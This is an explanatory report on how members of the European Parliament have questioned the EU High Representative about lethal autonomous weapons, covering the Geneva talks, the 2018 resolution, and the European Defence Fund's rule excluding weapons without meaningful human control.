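# European Parliament questions on autonomous weapons and the High Representative's replies

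## How members of the European Parliament question the High Representative

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) have repeatedly asked the High Representative, the European Union's foreign policy chief, what the EU is doing about them. The documented exchanges took place under Federica Mogherini (2014 to 2019), Josep Borrell (2019 to 2024) and Kaja Kallas, who took office in December 2024. This record is incomplete, so the number of exchanges is not reliable evidence of a trend.

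Governments dispute the exact definition of LAWS, but its core is that no person chooses the target or decides to attack. A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition as long as a pilot picks the target and fires. A munition that circles over an area and strikes whatever matches a stored profile falls inside it if nobody decides on the particular target or attack. The standard of meaningful human control requires a person to really make both decisions, but EU law has never defined it precisely. Cases between these two examples are harder to classify. An operator who approves a computer's proposed targets every few seconds is formally in charge, but it is debatable whether that person decides anything.

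Most diplomacy on autonomous weapons takes place in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a result. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an overview by a digital policy observatory, traces the talks from 2013, when the parties called for informal expert meetings. In 2016 they set up a standing forum, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which international organisations and campaign groups may also attend. The parties endorsed guiding principles in 2019, but the group then failed to agree on a substantive report from its 2020 sessions. Delegations repeatedly discussed the same options: a binding treaty, a political declaration, more work on how existing law applies, or no new measures. For 2024 and 2025 the parties told the group to formulate "elements of an instrument"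 by consensus, without specifying whether the instrument would be legally binding. A November 2024 draft would prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", a concept similar to meaningful human control.

### Two offices, one person

The High Representative conducts the common foreign and security policy (CFSP), chairs the meetings of EU foreign ministers and leads the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. The High Representative is also a Vice-President of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and manages most EU spending. MEPs use both titles when they address questions to the High Representative.

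The two titles carry very different powers. Under Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union, member states generally decide on the CFSP by unanimity, and the exceptions do not cover decisions with military or defence implications. Parliament cannot legislate on the CFSP. The revised framework agreement with the Commission, which the European Parliament (2026) approved on 11 March 2026, still treats the CFSP separately. Under the agreement, the Commission represents the EU in international negotiations, except in the CFSP and a few other cases, and undertakes only to take Parliament's views on the CFSP into account "as far as possible".

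When asked about the Geneva talks, a High Representative can defend what all 27 governments have agreed and propose that they agree to more. But a High Representative cannot promise that the EU will back a treaty while even one government objects, and the governments disagree on autonomous weapons. The Commission has more freedom where the EU treaties give it its own powers, such as proposing the rules for an EU budget programme, so it may be able to make promises that the High Representative cannot make as a diplomat. The reply can therefore depend on who gives it, and the High Representative does not always answer questions on foreign policy. In 2026 the Defence Commissioner answered one about the UN talks.

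### The path of a written question

Article 36 of the Treaty on European Union gives Parliament the right to question the High Representative on the Common Foreign and Security Policy (CFSP). Parliament's Rules of Procedure set out the procedure, currently in Rule 144. Older questions cite Rule 130 or Rule 138 because Parliament has renumbered its rules.

Any MEP, political group or committee may put a written question. The European Parliament's (2026) page on written questions lists four possible addressees: the President of the European Council, the Council (the ministers of the member states), the Commission, and the High Representative. Under the criteria in Annex III to the Rules (European Parliament, 2025), a question must fall exclusively within the addressee's competences or its sphere of activity, be of general interest, stay within 200 words and contain no more than three sub-questions.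 An MEP who wants to ask about the UN talks, EU research money and a definition of human control therefore has to fit all three into a paragraph or two.

Parliament also limits how many questions each member can ask. In 2014 the limit was five a month, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Parliamentary questions* (2014), yet MEPs tabled 58,840 written questions in the 2009 to 2014 term. A later revision of the Rules changed the limit to twenty questions over any three months.

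The addressee has six weeks to answer an ordinary question, whose number begins with E. Each member, group or committee may mark one question a month as a priority, which shortens the period to three weeks and changes the letter to P. In July 2026, for example, Sebastião Bugalho of the centre-right EPP group asked the High Representative about the humanitarian crisis in Sudan in priority question P-002936/2026.

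Before forwarding a question, Parliament's secretariat checks whether the addressee has answered an identical or similar one in the preceding six months. If so, the author normally gets a copy of the earlier question and answer, and the new question is not forwarded. Parliament's President can still forward it, but only if there are significant new developments and the author submits a reasoned request. The secretariat may also merge related questions, and it sends requests for facts and figures that Parliament's researchers already hold to those researchers. A similar rule applies to questions that only ask what became of a particular resolution, if the Commission has already reported on that in writing within the past six months.

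Because of these filters, an MEP who finds an answer evasive cannot count on getting a new one by asking again the next month. The lack of a second answer in the record is therefore weak evidence that the first one satisfied anybody or that the High Representative refused to say more.

In September 2020, Elżbieta Kruk, a Polish MEP, asked the Commission who writes its answers to MEPs' questions. Maroš Šefčovič, then a Commission Vice-President, explained in November that the Commission's departments consult one another on a draft, the responsible Commissioner completes and approves it, and the whole College of Commissioners validates the final text. The Commission then has it translated into the MEP's language and sends it to Parliament. The responsible Commissioner gives the answer on the Commission's behalf. Réseau Semences Paysannes, a French network of seed growers, reposted the exchange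 as *Parlement européen, Question avec demande de réponse écrite à la Commission n°E-004819/2020* (2020).

Kruk's question was meant to find out who the drafters were, but Šefčovič named none. He also did not describe the role of the EEAS, whose diplomats work on the subjects that MEPs raise with the High Representative. His account does establish that an answer given for the Commission is a collective text. It may carry the name of Mogherini, Borrell or Kallas, but the other Commissioners have approved it too, though the member states as such have not.

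Parliament publishes questions and answers on its website, but the answers are often late. In *The Commission's assessment of the quality of its answers to questions* (European Parliament, 2020), an oral question about written ones, MEPs complained that the Commission answered a priority question of 18 September 2019 on 14 November, after eight weeks instead of three. Anderson (2021), in *Lengthy delays to the Commission's answers to written questions*, reported waiting three months for an answer to another priority question. In May 2025 more than seventy MEPs signed a letter protesting that replies were late and "increasingly poor" in content, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary questions to European Commission are not "a bureaucratic formality"* (2025).

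The signatories relied on Article 230 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which obliges the Commission to reply to MEPs' questions. According to the ECR Group's *ECR leads push for accountability over Commission’s failure to answer*, they took this to mean a reply within a reasonable time. Šefčovič had accepted in 2020 that the Commission owed MEPs timely and pertinent answers, but said that Parliament had set the deadlines unilaterally and they did not legally bind the Commission. Both positions can be right, because the treaties require the Commission to answer but set no deadline. The volume of questions explains some of the delay. Between December 2019 and September 2020 the Commission received 5,459 questions and sent 4,118 replies, although the questions from the last few weeks of that period were not yet due.

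### When the Council answers

A question to the Council takes a different route, and the reply has a different standing. The Council's General Secretariat sends the draft reply to the Permanent Representatives Committee (Coreper), where the member states' ambassadors to the EU prepare ministers' decisions. The Council of the European Union's *Replies to questions for written answer submitted to the Council by Members* (2025), a two-page note dated 31 January, put six draft replies before the ambassadors together, three of them about Israel and the Palestinian territories. The country holding the Council presidency proposed adopting all six by silence procedure, under which a text is adopted unless a member state objects before a deadline set by the presidency.

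Disarmament questions are handled the same way. The Council of the European Union's *Reply to question for written answer submitted to the Council by Members* (2024) concerned a Portuguese MEP's question about the treaty banning nuclear weapons. EU governments are openly split on the matter, and the presidency again proposed silence. The practice dates back to at least October 2020, when a Council note used the same wording.

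Unlike an answer from the Commission, a Council reply has the assent of every member government. Since any government can block the text, officials have good reason to use only language that all 27 have accepted before. A Council reply is therefore good evidence of what the governments agree on, but is unlikely to contain anything new.

### Oral questions and debates

An oral question with debate to the High Representative must come from a committee, a political group or at least 5 per cent of MEPs, which is 36 people according to the European Parliament's page on oral questions (2026). They submit the text to Parliament's President, and the Conference of Presidents, made up of the President and the leaders of the political groups, decides whether to put it on the agenda. Under the European Parliament's Rule 142 (2025), a question lapses if it does not reach the draft agenda within three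 months.

If an oral question reaches the agenda, the High Representative normally has at least one week's notice, while the Council has three. These periods do not apply to questions about the common security and defence policy, the part of the CFSP that deals with military and civilian missions and defence capabilities, but the reply must come promptly enough to keep Parliament properly informed. One of the questioners, designated in advance, presents the question in the chamber, and the addressee answers. If that member is absent, the question lapses. After the debate, Parliament may vote on a resolution, which a written question cannot lead to directly.

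Oral questions often lapse, at least for some members. *Interrogazioni orali*, a public list kept by Dario Tamburrano, an Italian MEP of the Left group, has 19 entries, 18 of which lapsed without debate. One of these, on the transfer of European citizens' biometric data to the Trump administration, had 49 signatories, more than the 36 it needed, but lapsed in June 2026, three months after it was tabled. The list is weak evidence about Parliament as a whole, since an opposition member's questions may fare worse than those of a large group or a committee. But it does show that enough signatures do not guarantee a debate. The Conference of Presidents controls the agenda, and a question that its members leave off is published but not answered.

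MEPs have other ways to get the High Representative to speak. A political group can table a major interpellation, a longer written question of up to 500 words. Under the European Parliament's Rule 145 (2025), if the addressee has not answered within six weeks, the interpellation goes on the draft agenda at the author's request. This gives it more force than an ordinary written question, but Parliament allows only 30 a year. The European Parliament (2025) confirmed in its latest general reform of the Rules that Question Time, a plenary slot of about 90 minutes, may also be held with the High Representative. The High Representative can also make a statement in plenary, followed by a debate. Speakers in the chamber may go further than an official text, or may read one out.

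### Facts, positions and commitments

A reply can run to several paragraphs without obliging anyone to do anything. The simplest way to judge one is to sort its sentences into reports of fact, restatements of a position, and commitments.

A report of fact describes something that has happened or already exists, such as "The EU delivered three statements at the expert group's March session." (This example and the two below are invented.) A reader can check it against the records in Geneva, but it doesn't commit the EU to any future action. A restatement of a position repeats a view that the EU already holds, such as "The EU believes that humans must remain in control of the use of lethal force." A commitment is a statement whose fulfilment someone can check later, such as "The High Representative will submit a draft common position to the Council before 30 June."

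A reply makes a commitment only if it identifies who will act and what they will do. A statement that the EU "will continue to engage actively" is in the future tense but counts as a position, because no later event could show that the EU had failed to do so. A date makes a commitment much easier to test, but an undated promise to publish a document still counts, because readers can check whether the document has been published.

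Even a clear commitment in a written answer is a political undertaking, not a legal act. In the CFSP, fulfilling it may also depend on governments that did not sign the answer. An MEP can still use the commitment as the basis for a specific follow-up question after six months.

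## Mogherini in 2018: Parliament's call for a ban and a four-point reply

Parliament called for a ban on autonomous weapons on 27 February 2014, eight months before Mogherini took office, in a resolution on armed drones. The resolution passed by 534 votes to 49, with 10 abstentions (European Parliament, *Resolution on the use of armed drones*, 2014). Most of the text concerned drone strikes and targeted killings outside declared wars, but MEPs also called on the High Representative, the member states and the Council to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, which can carry out strikes without human intervention. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, thought this was probably Parliament's first such demand.

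The High Representative cannot ban a weapon but can propose a common position, which all the EU governments adopt in the Council and must then follow in their national policies. In 2014 Parliament asked for a common position on armed drones but not one on autonomous weapons, so it gave Catherine Ashton, then High Representative, no specific task she could carry out on autonomous weapons.

Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green MEP, also sent the High Representative a written question entitled "The EU's position on lethal autonomous weapon systems". *12 Written questions of Jan Philipp ALBRECHT*, a page on Parltrack, a site that tracks Parliament's work, lists the question. The listing gives only the title and the addressee, so it does not show what answer he received.

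### The debate of 11 September

In July 2018 MEPs repeated the demand in their recommendations for the next UN General Assembly. They asked governments to work for an international ban on weapons that lack human control over the use of force and, this time, to adopt a common position on autonomous weapons. The vote was 390 to 103 with 110 abstentions, according to *Parliamentary actions in Europe*, a round-up by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition of groups seeking a ban.

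Parliament had also planned a debate on the subject for its last plenary session before a UN meeting. EUobserver, a Brussels news site, reported that Parliament dropped it to make room for a debate on road safety and cleaner transport. At the time, MEPs were about to vote on a €500 million fund for military development.

The expert group in Geneva had finished its August session before MEPs held the debate on 11 September. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported that most states there had proposed starting treaty negotiations in 2019, but the group could not agree to do so. It settled on a set of possible guiding principles and more talks.

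The debate followed a statement by Mogherini, not a text that MEPs had submitted beforehand. According to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2018), she warned that drones might soon kill without anyone pulling the trigger. She compared the AI researchers who were refusing military work with the nuclear scientists who opposed nuclear weapons after the Second World War. She proposed that governments agree on principles for the military use of AI and set limits within which scientists could work freely.

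Mogherini called the Geneva principles a good starting point, closely in line with positions the EU had developed under EEAS coordination. She acknowledged that member states disagreed on some issues but said they all accepted that any use of force must comply with international law. The EU's position at the UN was that humans should always decide on the use of lethal force and exert "sufficient control" over the weapons. She added that the Commission and the Council were both working on the issue.

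Speakers for the Socialists, the Greens and the Left called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Ana Gomes, a Portuguese Socialist, wanted a binding common position that clearly prohibited the development of such weapons. She named the United Kingdom and France as reluctant governments and pointed to Taranis and nEUROn, their experimental combat drones. Reinhard Bütikofer of the Greens argued that states would probably not be the only ones to use such weapons if they existed.

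Others had doubts. Bogdan Zdrojewski, for the centre-right EPP, wanted human control and clear legal responsibility, but no rule that would end up blocking work on autonomous systems. Anna Fotyga, for the conservative ECR group, argued that the danger came mainly from authoritarian regimes, which tend not to obey international law, and that others could use a ban as a tool of manipulation. Psaledakis (2018) reported more generally that some MEPs feared for the EU's security if it gave up the weapons and others did not. This is a serious objection to a ban that only the EU observes, but a weaker one to an international treaty, although a treaty would still need a way to deal with governments that refuse to join or that cheat.

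Neena Gill, a British Socialist, asked how the Commission and the EEAS defined "meaningful human control", and what type and degree of control they meant. Mogherini replied to the debate as a whole in her closing speech and did not define the term. She said that the meaning of "lethal autonomous weapons" was not fully clear, and that this was why "we should define the key element of human control".

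Mogherini told MEPs that there was no agreement "at this stage" on regulatory measures, whether a legally binding instrument or a political declaration. She wanted governments to settle the content before choosing the forum and the instrument, because otherwise they might produce "an empty instrument that is not supported by the most relevant actors". A treaty without the main military powers would achieve less. But she did not say when the content would be clear enough for negotiations to begin, so a government that wanted no treaty could accept her approach indefinitely.

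### The resolution of 12 September

MEPs had seven motions before them, which differed most over whether to ban the weapons and how to define them. The Greens' *Resolutie van het Europees Parlement over autonome wapensystemen* (Bütikofer, Valero and colleagues, 2018) called for an international ban and for a common position before the CCW parties met in November. The EPP's *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (Gahler, Preda and colleagues, 2018) also called for a common position, but not a ban, and warned that "too many self-imposed restrictions" could make the EU lose its technological edge.

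The EPP's definitions were much narrower too. A weapon would count as autonomous if its makers had specifically designed it to modify its built-in logic, disregard its original task and change its rules of engagement without human interaction. A circling munition that strikes whatever matches a stored profile would not meet that definition, because it does what its makers programmed it to do. Human control would count as meaningful if the operator could change the task or break off an attack to comply with the laws of war, even if a computer had chosen the target.

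The two groups then joined four others behind a common text, which Parliament adopted by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), an official summary, defines the weapons by their lack of meaningful human control. On this point the Greens' approach prevailed over the EPP's. About 82 per cent of those taking part voted in favour, compared with 90 per cent in 2014, but this time the text was devoted to autonomous weapons.

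Parliament's most specific demand was a common position ensuring meaningful human control, which it wanted before the CCW meeting ten weeks later, in November. Conn (2018), in *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*, quotes the requirement that this control apply "including during deployment". Without those words, a government could argue, as the Netherlands did, that careful programming before deployment is enough control.

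MEPs also urged Mogherini and the governments to help start treaty talks. They wanted "a legally binding instrument prohibiting" the weapons, as quoted in PAX's *Crunch Time* (2019). Mogherini could pursue both demands but fulfil neither without the governments. Two days after the vote, the Council's General Secretariat sent ministers and ambassadors a list of the 39 acts Parliament had adopted that week. The Council of the European Union's *RESOLUTIONS and DECISIONS adopted by the European Parliament* (2018) invited them to "take note" of the list.

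### How far the EU position matched the resolution

After the vote, the EEAS published *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* (2018), which summed up the EU position in four points and described it as "reflected in the Resolution". The table compares the four points with what Parliament asked for.

| EU position according to the EEAS | Parliament in September 2018 |
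|---|---|
| International law, including the laws of war and human rights law, applies to all weapons | Undisputed in the debate; the EPP's motion contains the same principle |
| Humans decide on the use of lethal force, control the weapons and remain accountable | Meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets |
| The CCW is the right forum | A common position in time for the CCW meeting; no forum named in the demand for treaty negotiations |
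| Rules should not hamper civilian research, including AI | A concern of some speakers, but not among the demands in Parliament's summary |
| No equivalent | Negotiations on a legally binding prohibition |

The EEAS was largely right about human control and international law. MEPs cannot have taken these ideas from Mogherini's speech, because the Greens' and the EPP's motions were dated 5 September. But both motions cited earlier EU statements in Geneva, so the EU's diplomats may well have influenced the drafting.

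However, the EEAS did not match Parliament's demand for a treaty. It came closest in the same article, which said that regulation should define "the prohibited aspects of such technology". The article did not say whether this regulation would be a treaty, and the EEAS did not call for negotiations. Its claim therefore holds for principles that almost nobody in Parliament disputed, but not for the prohibition that MEPs had put at the centre of the debate.

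The EU took the same position in its next statement in Geneva, on 22 November. Its delegation called for human control over a weapon's entire life cycle and supported another year of expert talks. According to the EEAS's *EU Statement* (2018), the delegation wanted to make progress "without closing off any particular future option". That left room for a treaty, but the delegation did not ask for negotiations or a ban.

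In *Contested views?*, Badell and Schmitt (2022) drew on documents and interviews with seven diplomats and officials, and found that the governments still had no common foreign policy position on the weapons after Parliament's deadline had passed. Austria wanted a treaty, for example, while France regarded a political declaration as the end point. Badell and Schmitt also concluded that the 2018 resolution had not changed what the EU delegation or the member states' missions did in Geneva.

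### Defence ministers and the Global Tech Panel

Mogherini had told MEPs that she intended to raise the issue with defence ministers at one of their next Council meetings. She gave no firm date and committed only to a discussion.

Before that discussion, Mogherini spoke about autonomous weapons at the European Defence Agency's annual conference in Brussels on 29 November 2018. She headed the agency, which helps member states develop military capabilities together. About 400 people from governments, armed forces, industry and elsewhere attended, according to Defense News' *EU members seek common ground on autonomous weapons* (2018). Jorge Domecq, the agency's chief executive, told them that autonomous applications were already "crucial capabilities" and would become more important for defence.

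In *Speech by High Representative/Vice-President Federica Mogherini at the Annual Conference* (2018), Mogherini repeated that humans must always remain in control of lethal force. She also said that Europe had to invest in AI, robotics and automated systems for defence, and warned that almost half of global private investment in AI start-ups was happening in China. Badell and Schmitt treat the conference as a result of Parliament's resolution. The published speech gives little support for this, since Mogherini mentioned neither the resolution nor a treaty.

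The ministers discussed AI informally in Bucharest in January 2019 and put it on their agenda in Helsinki on 29 August, almost a year after the debate in Parliament. The EEAS's *EU defence ministers discuss AI with Global Tech Panel experts* quotes Mogherini as saying that the Helsinki talks covered autonomous weapons and the need for "standards and regulations". She had done what she told MEPs she would do, but the EEAS reported no decision or common position by the ministers.

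Members of the Global Tech Panel had joined the ministers for dinner the evening before. Mogherini created the panel in April 2018 to bring technology companies and diplomats together, and in the September debate she presented it as a place to look for answers on autonomous weapons. The EEAS's *Global Tech Panel focuses on tech for human development and security* (2018) lists 14 members, including Microsoft's president Brad Smith, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. The members met in New York two weeks after the debate and agreed to keep reflecting on the weapons. They discussed the subject there again in September 2019.

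The EEAS told EUobserver that it had no records of the panel's meetings, although members had received "summary letters" from Mogherini (*Mogherini's tech experts talk more freely in secret*). Badell and Schmitt could not establish what policies the panel had recommended, or whether Mogherini or Borrell had acted on its advice. MEPs therefore could not check whether the panel had brought the EU closer to the definition of human control that Gill had asked for. Borrell kept the panel going. According to the EEAS's *Global Tech Panel*, the panel last met on 18 February 2021, in a video conference on the world's recovery from the pandemic.

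## Borrell and Breton, 2019 to 2021: the UN talks and the rule on EU money

Josep Borrell succeeded Mogherini at the end of 2019. An MEP then asked about autonomous weapons in written question E-004779/2020, probably around September 2020. Kruk's question about who drafts the Commission's answers dates from that month and has a number only 40 higher. Borrell replied on the Commission's behalf before 29 April 2021, since he still called the European Defence Fund (EDF) regulation a draft. The EDF is the EU's 2021–2027 budget programme for joint defence research and development.

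### Borrell's reply, sentence by sentence

In *Parliamentary question*, Borrell reported that the EU was "actively involved" in the expert group's discussions in Geneva. A reader can check that the EU delegation spoke there, but not how active it was. He repeated the position that the CCW is the right forum because it combines diplomatic, legal and military expertise. He added that the group had agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019 and was now working out how to apply them, aiming to present a framework paper by 2021. Borrell was reporting the group's plan rather than promising a result, and the group decides by consensus.

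Two further positions were that all weapons must comply with international law and that governments should avoid hampering research and development, because the same technologies have civilian and military uses. In 2018 the EEAS had asked for this protection only for civilian research.

In his last two sentences, Borrell said that the draft EDF regulation required projects to comply with the law and with ethical principles, and that the fund would not pay for certain autonomous weapons. Only the last statement passes the test for a commitment, since the Commission runs the fund and anyone can check what it finances. However, Borrell was describing a rule that Parliament and the Council had already negotiated, not offering the MEP a concession.

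He mentioned human control only as a condition for funding, whereas Mogherini's four points had included it as a general principle. The difference probably reflects drafting rather than a change of policy. In its statement of 28 September 2020, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the European Union delegation was still seeking agreement on what "sufficient human control and judgment" required.

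The framework paper soon fell behind schedule. The pandemic cut the group's 2020 meetings from two to one, and Russia was reluctant to take part in hybrid sessions, according to Badell and Schmitt. On 26 April 2021 the group's chair, Marc Pecsteen, was still asking governments for written suggestions on what the framework might contain. In 2024 the group was still trying to formulate "elements of an instrument".

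### Whose position was "the EU position"?

Borrell was right to describe the choice of forum as "the EU position", because the governments agreed on the CCW. They also agreed that international humanitarian law applies and that people must keep control over the use of force. But they still had no common foreign policy position on the weapons, and an EU official told Badell and Schmitt that the delegation in Geneva could present positions only where all the governments agreed.

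The governments disagreed first about whether new law was needed. Austria, Slovenia and Croatia were open to a binding agreement, while in 2020 Poland and Hungary moved closer to the position of the United States, which saw no need for new rules.

They also disagreed about whether the EU should speak at all. In 2020 the EU delegation wanted to submit a joint commentary on the 11 principles, but Austria and some other states opposed it. Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland and Luxembourg preferred to work with Brazil, Chile, Mexico and New Zealand, because they feared that an EU label would make other regions suspicious. France wanted to keep the EU out because it regarded the subject as a matter of national sovereignty. Both supporters and opponents of a treaty therefore had reasons to limit the EU's role.

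The account of Austria's objection comes from a single interview with a member state's representative, but it is consistent with what the EU did in public. In its September statement, the EU delegation welcomed the commentaries that individual states had submitted and did not offer one of its own.

A joint text followed in 2021. On 16 June the head of the EU delegation, Lotte Knudsen, answered Pecsteen's request for suggestions with a letter on behalf of the EU and its member states (European Union, 2021). The EEAS published the substance two weeks later as the *EU joint contribution on possible consensus recommendations* (European Union, 2021). Badell and Schmitt, whose research ended in May, had been too pessimistic in expecting no active EU role until the Geneva talks reached a result.

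The contribution went further than Borrell's reply. Most importantly, it said that armed forces may deploy a lethal autonomous weapon only when they can exert an "appropriate/sufficient level of human control". The operator should understand how the system works and how it may affect its surroundings. The people who plan or decide on an attack must assess the context and remain responsible for deploying the weapon. The EU also suggested rigorous testing, training, and exchanges of information on how states review the legality of new weapons.

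These proposals for a framework did not bind any member state, and the governments did not ask for a treaty or a prohibition. They also left open how much control was needed, as the slash between "appropriate" and "sufficient" suggests, and proposed that the expert group determine it. According to the text, control could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. That leaves room for the Dutch argument about careful programming, although the duty to assess the context of an attack makes that argument harder to sustain.

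### A defence programme without an ethics review

Parliament had more influence over the EU budget, because it adopts the rules of a spending programme jointly with the Council. MEPs had announced in the 2018 resolution that they would seek limits on autonomous weapons in the future EDF, according to the European Parliament's summary.

Thierry Breton, the Commissioner responsible for the defence industry, answered the questions about these limits. The first exchange concerned the European Defence Industrial Development Programme (EDIDP), the EDF's predecessor for developing military equipment. In its answer to question E-003854/2019, the Commission had indicated that the programme's rules did not provide for an ethics review. The same MEP suggested in priority question P-004070/2020 that this answer contradicted statements made in Parliament.

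On 28 September, in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, Breton (2020) denied any contradiction. He confirmed that the EDIDP regulation did not provide for a review of ethical, legal and social aspects. Instead, a committee of EU officials checked that proposals respected international humanitarian law, notably the Geneva Conventions. Unlike an ethics review, such a check cannot reject a weapon that existing law allows, which matters for autonomous weapons because governments disagree about whether that law is enough.

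The EU had ethics reviews for its early research programme of the same period, the Preparatory Action on Defence Research, but not for the programme that brought equipment closer to use. Vranken (2019, *ELSA Reviews*) obtained redacted expert reports on one of the research projects, PYTHIA, from the European Defence Agency.

Breton's one checkable commitment about the old programme was that the Commission would write a retrospective evaluation and send it to Parliament. For the future, he quoted the first part of the EDF's restriction on autonomous weapons but left out the words that limit it to strikes against humans, which made the restriction look broader than it was.

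Breton gave a fuller version on 11 May 2021 in his answer to E-000738/2021, *Artificial intelligence funding under the European Defence Fund* (Breton, 2021). He put the fund at €7.9 billion, of which €2.6 billion was for research. No fixed share was for AI. The Commission would choose topics in annual work programmes, screen proposals for ethical problems, with help from independent experts, and reject unacceptable ones. It would also monitor the ethical aspects of funded projects. That is a commitment too, but outsiders can check the quality of the monitoring only if the Commission publishes enough about it.

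The budget has since grown to €9.453 billion, including €3.151 billion for research. Between 4 and 8 per cent of the total must go to disruptive technologies, meaning those that could radically change how armed forces operate. AI projects may qualify, but the law reserves no money for them specifically.

### What the exclusion covers

Article 10(6) of *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) bars the European Defence Fund (EDF) from paying for work on lethal autonomous weapons that lack "the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" when they carry out strikes against humans. The EU may still fund "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes".

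The Commission's original proposal had no such article, only a remark in the preamble that eligibility should follow developments in international law. Parliament added the exclusion during the negotiations. According to Badell and Schmitt, the Greens had pushed for it. MEPs approved a partial agreement on 17 April 2019, as the European Parliament's *Proposal for a Regulation establishing the European Defence Fund* records, and all 27 governments later voted for the regulation.

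*The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024), an analysis for the disarmament organisation Article 36, compares Parliament's first wording with the narrower final text. MEPs had wanted to exclude weapons "without meaningful human control" over selecting and attacking individual targets, but the law excludes only those without *the possibility* of such control. For example, a drone might have one mode in which an operator approves each attack and another in which it attacks alone. Because control is possible, the drone appears to be eligible for funding even if its users intend to rely on the second mode. Borrell had paraphrased the rule as excluding weapons that "do not envisage" human control, which could be stricter, because a designer may make control possible without planning for anyone to exercise it.

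The control must extend to "selection and engagement decisions", meaning the choice of target and the decision to attack it. The wording is less clear about a weapon that leaves a person in charge of only one of these. If a computer picks the targets and an operator approves the attacks, the Commission has to decide whether the operator's approval amounts to control over both steps. The regulation provides little guidance, because the 24 terms it defines do not include "meaningful human control" or "lethal autonomous weapons".

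Parliament's first version did not limit the rule to strikes against humans either. With that limit, a weapon that attacks only uncrewed vehicles or radar equipment falls outside the rule. A weapon that attacks crewed tanks is harder to classify, because it may be designed to recognise the vehicle but will probably kill the people inside. The exception for defensive systems narrows the rule further. It protects funding for equipment such as interceptors, which may have to react to an incoming missile faster than a person can. But an army can describe many weapons as serving "defensive purposes".

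A hypothetical project shows what the rule does exclude. A consortium wants to build a drone that searches a stretch of front line for people in enemy uniform and attacks them. To protect it from jamming, the designers leave out any radio link, so nobody can approve or cancel an attack after launch. The drone selects and attacks people by itself and has no defensive purpose. The Commission should therefore refuse to fund it, unless the Commission accepts that choosing the area and time beforehand is meaningful control.

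IntSen2, a project from the EDF's 2021 calls, uses AI to analyse satellite images for intelligence. It was one of four AI projects that together received more than €25.57 million, according to Shephard Media's *European Commission allocates over €25.5 million to AI projects*. Commanders might use its analysis to choose targets, but the project falls outside the exclusion because the software is not a weapon and carries out no strikes.

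The exclusion does not cover national spending, so any government may pay for the hypothetical drone from its own budget. The regulation also leaves export policy to the member states. Companies own the results of most EDF research projects, and the exclusion does not prevent a company from developing navigation or image recognition software with EU money, then using national money to build it into a weapon that the EDF could not have funded.

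Turek nevertheless regards the rule as a precedent, since it was the first binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. The regulation separately bars funding for anything that international law prohibits, so Turek thinks the additional rule suggests that lawmakers did not consider existing law sufficient. But Parliament's own account of the negotiations gives autonomous weapons without human control as an example of prohibited products, so the lawmakers may only have wanted to remove any doubt.

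Turek's stronger point is that some governments that opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in Geneva accepted it as a workable legal test in Brussels. France had objected in 2016 that "meaningful" was too imprecise, yet it voted for the regulation. Still, accepting a condition on shared money is much easier than accepting one on a national arsenal. Seven weeks after the regulation became law, the same 27 governments sent Geneva a joint contribution that used "appropriate/sufficient" instead of "meaningful".

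### How the Commission screens projects

The Commission relies on its ethics procedure to identify problems before it signs a funding agreement. The applicants first assess their own project. In its guidelines, the Commission asks which functions of a weapon will be automated or autonomous, and whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. If the system supports human decisions, the applicants must explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of the process.

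The Commission and its independent experts then screen the proposals. Those that raise serious issues get a fuller assessment, and the Commission can then write conditions into the funding agreement or reject the project. This is a clear improvement on the EDIDP, but the screening starts from the applicants' description of their weapon, and they have an interest in making it look unproblematic.

The regulation requires the procedure to be "as transparent as possible". In May 2024 the European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT), a group of campaign organisations, asked for the ethics documents on all 101 projects funded from the 2021 and 2022 calls. In June it appealed for three documents that the Commission had identified but not disclosed. In the published correspondence, *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund*, ENAAT also complained of too much reliance on self-assessment.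 The Commission decided the appeal on 1 August, but the public log of the request does not show whether the Commission released the documents.

An anonymous EU official told Badell and Schmitt that the screening might become a blueprint for international rules, and that the Commission could regulate autonomous weapons within the EU if the UN talks failed. One official's remark is weak evidence of such a plan, and the Commission's 2021 proposal for a law on AI left military uses to the common foreign and security policy.

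### Did Parliament soften its demand in 2021?

On 20 January 2021 Parliament adopted a resolution on AI and international law, from the French MEP Gilles Lebreton, by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. Of those taking part, 53 per cent voted in favour, compared with 82 per cent for the 2018 resolution, though Tigner, in *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI*, called the adoption "overwhelming". The two votes are hard to compare because the new text also dealt with health care, transport and other civilian uses of AI, so an MEP could have voted against it for reasons unrelated to weapons.

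Badell and Schmitt argue that Parliament softened its position between 2018, when it called for a ban, and 2021, when it accepted that armed forces could use autonomous weapons if people controlled the decisions to select and attack targets. The European Parliament's summary gives this reading some support. It includes the view that such weapons should be a last resort and lawful only under strict human control, which implies that some uses would be lawful.

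But MEPs repeated their demand for a ban on "killer robots" and asked for an EU strategy to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Badell and Schmitt write that Parliament "recalled" its earlier position and "instead" allowed some use. In a resolution, recalling a position normally means restating it, and Turek reads the 2021 text that way.

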